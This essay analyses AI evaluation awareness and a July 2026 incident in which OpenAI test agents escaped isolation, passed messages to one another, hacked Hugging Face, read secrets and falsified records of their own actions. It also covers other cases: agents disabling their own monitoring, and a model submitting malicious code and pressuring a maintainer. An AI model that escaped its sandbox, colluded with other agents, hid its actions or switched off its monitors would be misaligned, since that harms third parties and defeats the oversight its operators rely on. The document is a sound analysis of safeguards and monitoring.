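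It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes what models do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites mixed evidence. Models that say they are in a test often behave more safely, and in one set of experiments, adding or removing such statements in a model's written reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. But in reasoning models with downloadable weights, the same kind of edit had little or no effect on the answers. Other research suggests that models may behave more safely after learning about tests in training, even if they never mention being in one, so reading their reasoning would not reveal the effect.

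*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models from seven families, distinguishes between recognising a test and acting differently because of it. A model makes its test results misleading only if it does both.

*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, suggests how large the effect might be. In dangerous tasks where researchers could read the model's reasoning, models suspected a test in 19% of episodes that called for a single response and 6% of those in which they controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Even so, in one episode a model reasoned that refusing to pour a substance might be the right answer in a simulated test, then poured it anyway.

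Suppose suspicion caused the whole difference between 24% and 39%. If the model suspected a test in a fifth of episodes, researchers would measure an unsafe rate of 36%, slightly below the true rate of 39% in real use. If it always recognised the test, they would measure 24%. The real effect could be smaller, because the tasks that made the model suspicious may also have been the most obviously dangerous. *SayDo* concludes that suspicion did not appear to influence outcomes systematically.

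More realistic tests might help with this problem, though more tests of the same kind would not solve it. OpenAI built tests from failures it had seen in real use and found that models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely once deployed. Researchers can also look inside a model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. This gives evaluators a different kind of evidence, but only if they can access the model's internals.

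Limits on an AI system's access, such as blocking it from the internet, provide protection even if every test result is misleading. But companies often use test results to decide how strict those limits should be. If a company gives a model more access because it behaved well in tests, a single mistake can make both the tests and the limits fail.

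## The July 2026 breach by OpenAI agents

Limits on an AI system's access can also fail during testing. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had intended several safeguards to back one another up, and it has since published enough detail to compare why they failed.

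### What happened

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a software weakness to retrieve a hidden code. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some of these may be impossible. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline.

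The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They also left messages for one another on that service. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who work at the AI risk research organizations METR and Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

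The agents were mostly trying to cheat. Many had already worked out the hidden codes, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the automatic scorer would also check how they had found the codes. They searched Hugging Face largely for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

| Date (2026) | Event |
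|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; around this time an internal team notices this and the messages |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the hacking test, but they let it continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the package service, and take it offline |
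| 7 July | The tests resume with a repaired service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
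| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one, and copied four private code repositories, credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models or datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, though OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that the agents compromised credentials on four other platforms.

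Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses language models to pick out serious security alerts. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident.

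### Which safeguards shared a cause

OpenAI's safeguards were backups for one another, since any one of them could have prevented the harm if it had worked early enough. The published accounts establish a shared cause for only some of the failures.

| Safeguard | In place? | What happened | Was the cause shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to behave well | Yes | Failed in hundreds of agents | Partly, with isolation |
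| Filters, safety instructions and automatic review of actions | Not for this test | Could not help | Yes, one decision removed them all |
| Blocking the internet | Yes | Failed | Yes, through the package service |
| Keeping agents apart | Yes | Failed | Yes, through the package service |
| Monitoring the agents' written reasoning | Not for this test | Could not help | Probably, with the missing filters |
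| Security alerts | Yes | Worked on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but did not reveal the attack on Hugging Face in time | Not established |
| Human response | Yes | Did not stop the tests in time | Not established |
| Telling the victim | Yes | Came a week after the attack | Yes, it depended on detection |
| Hugging Face's own defences | Yes | Let the agents in, then detected them | Separate |

The clearest common cause is OpenAI's decision to run the test without the safeguards it uses in its products. OpenAI had a good reason for this, since filters that block hacking would have hidden how well the model could hack. But switching off safeguards makes it more likely that all of them fail together. If four independent safeguards each fail 10% of the time, all four fail together once in 10,000 cases. Switching off two of them raises this to once in 100, because those two then fail every time.

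The missing safeguards might have helped a lot. In an OpenAI test, the company's usual product instructions and the software around the model reduced the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. However, OpenAI designed the test after the breach, when it already knew what kind of misbehaviour to test for.

The reasoning monitors were missing because OpenAI had used them mainly for its staff's coding agents and many of its large training runs, and had not extended them to these tests. Both gaps are consistent with a belief that internal tests needed less protection than products, but OpenAI does not say that anyone reasoned this way. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, it had improved the monitors with hindsight, so the version available in early July might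 have done worse.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its scorers and monitors used. An automatic monitor, a human reviewer and an outside investigator may all rely on the same record, so an agent that can change it can mislead all three.

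The barrier between the agents and the internet and the barrier between the agents themselves both depended on the package service, so a single flaw in the service could defeat both. The repair in early July closed the flaw that OpenAI had found, but the agents still needed the service and soon found another flaw in it. They were back on the internet by 8 July, within about a day of the tests resuming.

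The failures of training and isolation also reinforced each other. OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when agents could already use the message board and reach the internet. It later found training tasks in which agents had been rewarded after getting around restrictions, and such rewards make a model more likely to do the same again. The gaps in isolation in May therefore probably helped produce a model that was better at escaping in July. OpenAI says only that rewarding such behaviour may have contributed.

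### Alarms that did not stop the agents

Monitoring is one of the safety measures that back each other up, but it helps only if the alarm sounds and somebody then stops the agents.

On 27 June, staff traced the alert to a hacking test whose agents were using the package service as a message board and a route to other systems, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. When another alert came on 5 July, the leaders handling it did not understand why the message board mattered, although an internal team had seen one in May and responders had seen one in June.

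One plausible explanation is that the alarms seemed less urgent because hacking looks normal during a hacking test. If so, the test would be another common cause, since it also justified removing the filters. No published source establishes this. OpenAI is still reviewing its response, which Wijk and colleagues did not investigate.

The agents remained active for more than four hours after the alert that finally exposed them, which came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43 and created a new administrator account at 16:48. The secrets included credentials for sensors in OpenAI's security monitoring, so the failure of isolation could also have disabled some of the monitoring.

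Hugging Face's defences were the most independent, because a different company ran them with different staff and software. The agents got in through flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, but its monitoring did not depend on anyone at OpenAI recognising the problem. When Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, however, those models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a victim's investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers.

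OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors for all tool-using training and tests with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. This is an improvement, since on 27 June the test continued by default. OpenAI is also adding two separate layers of network isolation around its riskier work. Its plan to use its own models to look for weaknesses in these layers is sensible, but models from the same company may overlook the same flaws as the agents' monitors.

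### One escape among thousands of agents

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and a single escape could be enough to cause harm. Good behaviour by the agents was therefore an all-must-succeed arrangement. Suppose that each of 10,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. If they act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or 63%. Copies of one model tend to act alike, and for a fixed individual rate this would bunch the escapes into fewer tests and lower that figure. But the message board didn't leave the individual rate fixed. One agent's discovery gave hundreds of others a way out, so a single failure triggered more.

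The agents shared methods and also influenced one another's behaviour. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. Many wrote that the attack was unethical or outside their task but took part anyway. Others refused, and a few took steps to stop the transfer of private data, but this did not offset the actions of the hundreds that continued.

### The UN panel and its critics

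In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced its first report on a specific issue on 21 September. The UN General Assembly had established the 40-expert panel in 2025. The panel concluded that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked" and that safeguards were not keeping up with what AI can do. It was more concerned about the training methods, because they can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

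In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and Ericson object that this treats a company's failure as a mystery about its model. They argue that OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They want to focus on legal liability, and they warn against reading the agents' messages as evidence of humanlike intentions.

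They are right that OpenAI chose the training, the tasks and the protection, and the large effect of its product safeguards supports this. But they go too far in claiming that the system did exactly what OpenAI built it to do. Some agents in the same test saw the message board and declined to take part, so the setting did not fully determine the behaviour. A company can also be liable for using a training method that nobody knows how to make reliable. Better security would have contained these agents, but it would not have made the next model more inclined to stay within its limits. Holding a company liable would give it a reason to improve both security and training.

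The published accounts are not fully independent of each other. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel's report, draws on both companies' disclosures and on the investigation by Wijk and colleagues. The investigators took no payment, and OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts with them. But they depended on OpenAI for this data, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. They say they disclosed every important removal. Hugging Face had its own records, but only of what happened on its side. If something is missing from OpenAI's logs, it could also be missing from every account of events inside OpenAI.

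### Similar incidents at other companies

Within weeks of the breach, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios. OpenAI later disclosed more cases of its own. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counts 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June. In one June case, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

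Nineteen cases from one company, mostly within two months, are not independent evidence, because they may involve related models and the same gaps in monitoring. Two more recent cases show another way for safeguards to fail together. ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems watching them. If an agent can switch off its own monitor, a failure in training can also cause monitoring to fail.

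In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute describes a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. As at OpenAI, the test ran with the safeguards against hacking turned off, but the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, so the incident did not involve a failure of isolation.

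When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not reduce the attacks. When asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful. OpenAI's agents showed a similar gap between what they wrote about the attack and what they did. Similar training methods could explain the similarity, since developers commonly reward agents for completing tasks. OpenAI says that all current leading language models find unintended ways to earn rewards. Training is therefore the best-supported common cause across companies, but nobody has compared the companies' training runs to test this.

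More than one company also leaves safeguards out of internal work. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons, for example, did not run on the platforms where it collected human feedback. There is less evidence of haste. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over the package service, which looks hasty in hindsight, but the published accounts do not show that a deadline or a competitor was the reason.

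Some of the incidents may have happened at different times but come to light together, because companies had a strong reason to search their old records after July. If a company has ten such incidents a month and starts finding 80% of them instead of 10%, its monthly count rises from one to eight even though its agents behave no worse. A company that discloses many incidents may also be more open than one that discloses none. This problem affects the companies' safety grades too.

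### What known incidents leave out

Incidents like the Hugging Face breach usually become public because several safeguards have failed. They can show how safeguards fail together, but not how often they do. For example, if two safeguards each failed in 1,000 of 10,000 dangerous situations, the public would hear only about the situations in which both failed.

| | Independent failures | Half of each safeguard's failures shared |
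|---|---|---|
| Both fail, and the public hears of it | 100 | 500 |
| Only one fails | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| Neither fails | 8,100 | 8,500 |

Researchers can't tell from public incidents alone whether the two safeguards fail independently, because both will have failed in every such incident either way. The number of incidents isn't enough to tell either, because outsiders don't know how many dangerous situations there were.

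Records of near misses, in which one safeguard fails and another prevents the harm, would help. Of the 1,000 cases where the first safeguard fails, the second holds in 900 in the first column and only 500 in the second column. Other industries collect such cases. *Sellafield safety incidents revealed in new ONR report* (Shield, 2026) describes one at a British nuclear site that September. A compressor supplying air to workers' protective suits failed, the backup air supply also failed, and the workers escaped in an emergency evacuation. A record of accidents alone would include these two failures only if the evacuation had failed too.

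OpenAI had near misses before July. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated project used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence of a link to the later attack. If OpenAI had recognised and counted such cases, it would have had several examples of training and isolation failing together before the serious harm.

However, near-miss counts alone cannot show whether two safeguards fail independently. The second column has 500 cases where both safeguards fail, 500 where only the first does and 500 where only the second does. Two independent safeguards that each fail half the time would produce the same counts across 2,000 situations. To tell the difference, investigators also need to know how often neither safeguard failed.

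People also leave out near misses. Australian Aviation's *ATSB finds major gap in aerial firefighting incident reporting* (2026) describes a survey of 149 pilots by Australia's transport safety investigator. Of the 91 who said they had experienced an incident between 2017 and 2022, only 52 (57%) said they had reported it. If people reported every double failure but only 57% of single ones, the second safeguard in the independent example would seem to fail in 16% of the cases where the first fails, instead of 10%. Incomplete reporting can therefore make independent safeguards look correlated.

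The UN panel points out that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. Arete News' *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026) reports that UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, called for mandatory reporting after OpenAI notified it of activity that had targeted its system more than 16,000 times. A shared reporting system would be most useful if companies also had to report which safeguards worked and how many tests they ran.

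AI companies can replay recorded actions, which gives them an advantage over nuclear plants and airlines. In ordinary use, if the first safeguard stops an agent, nobody learns whether the second would have stopped it too. OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer over records from the breach and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Companies could measure how often their monitors miss the same dangerous actions by running every monitor over a random sample of ordinary tests and having people check some of the actions that none flagged.
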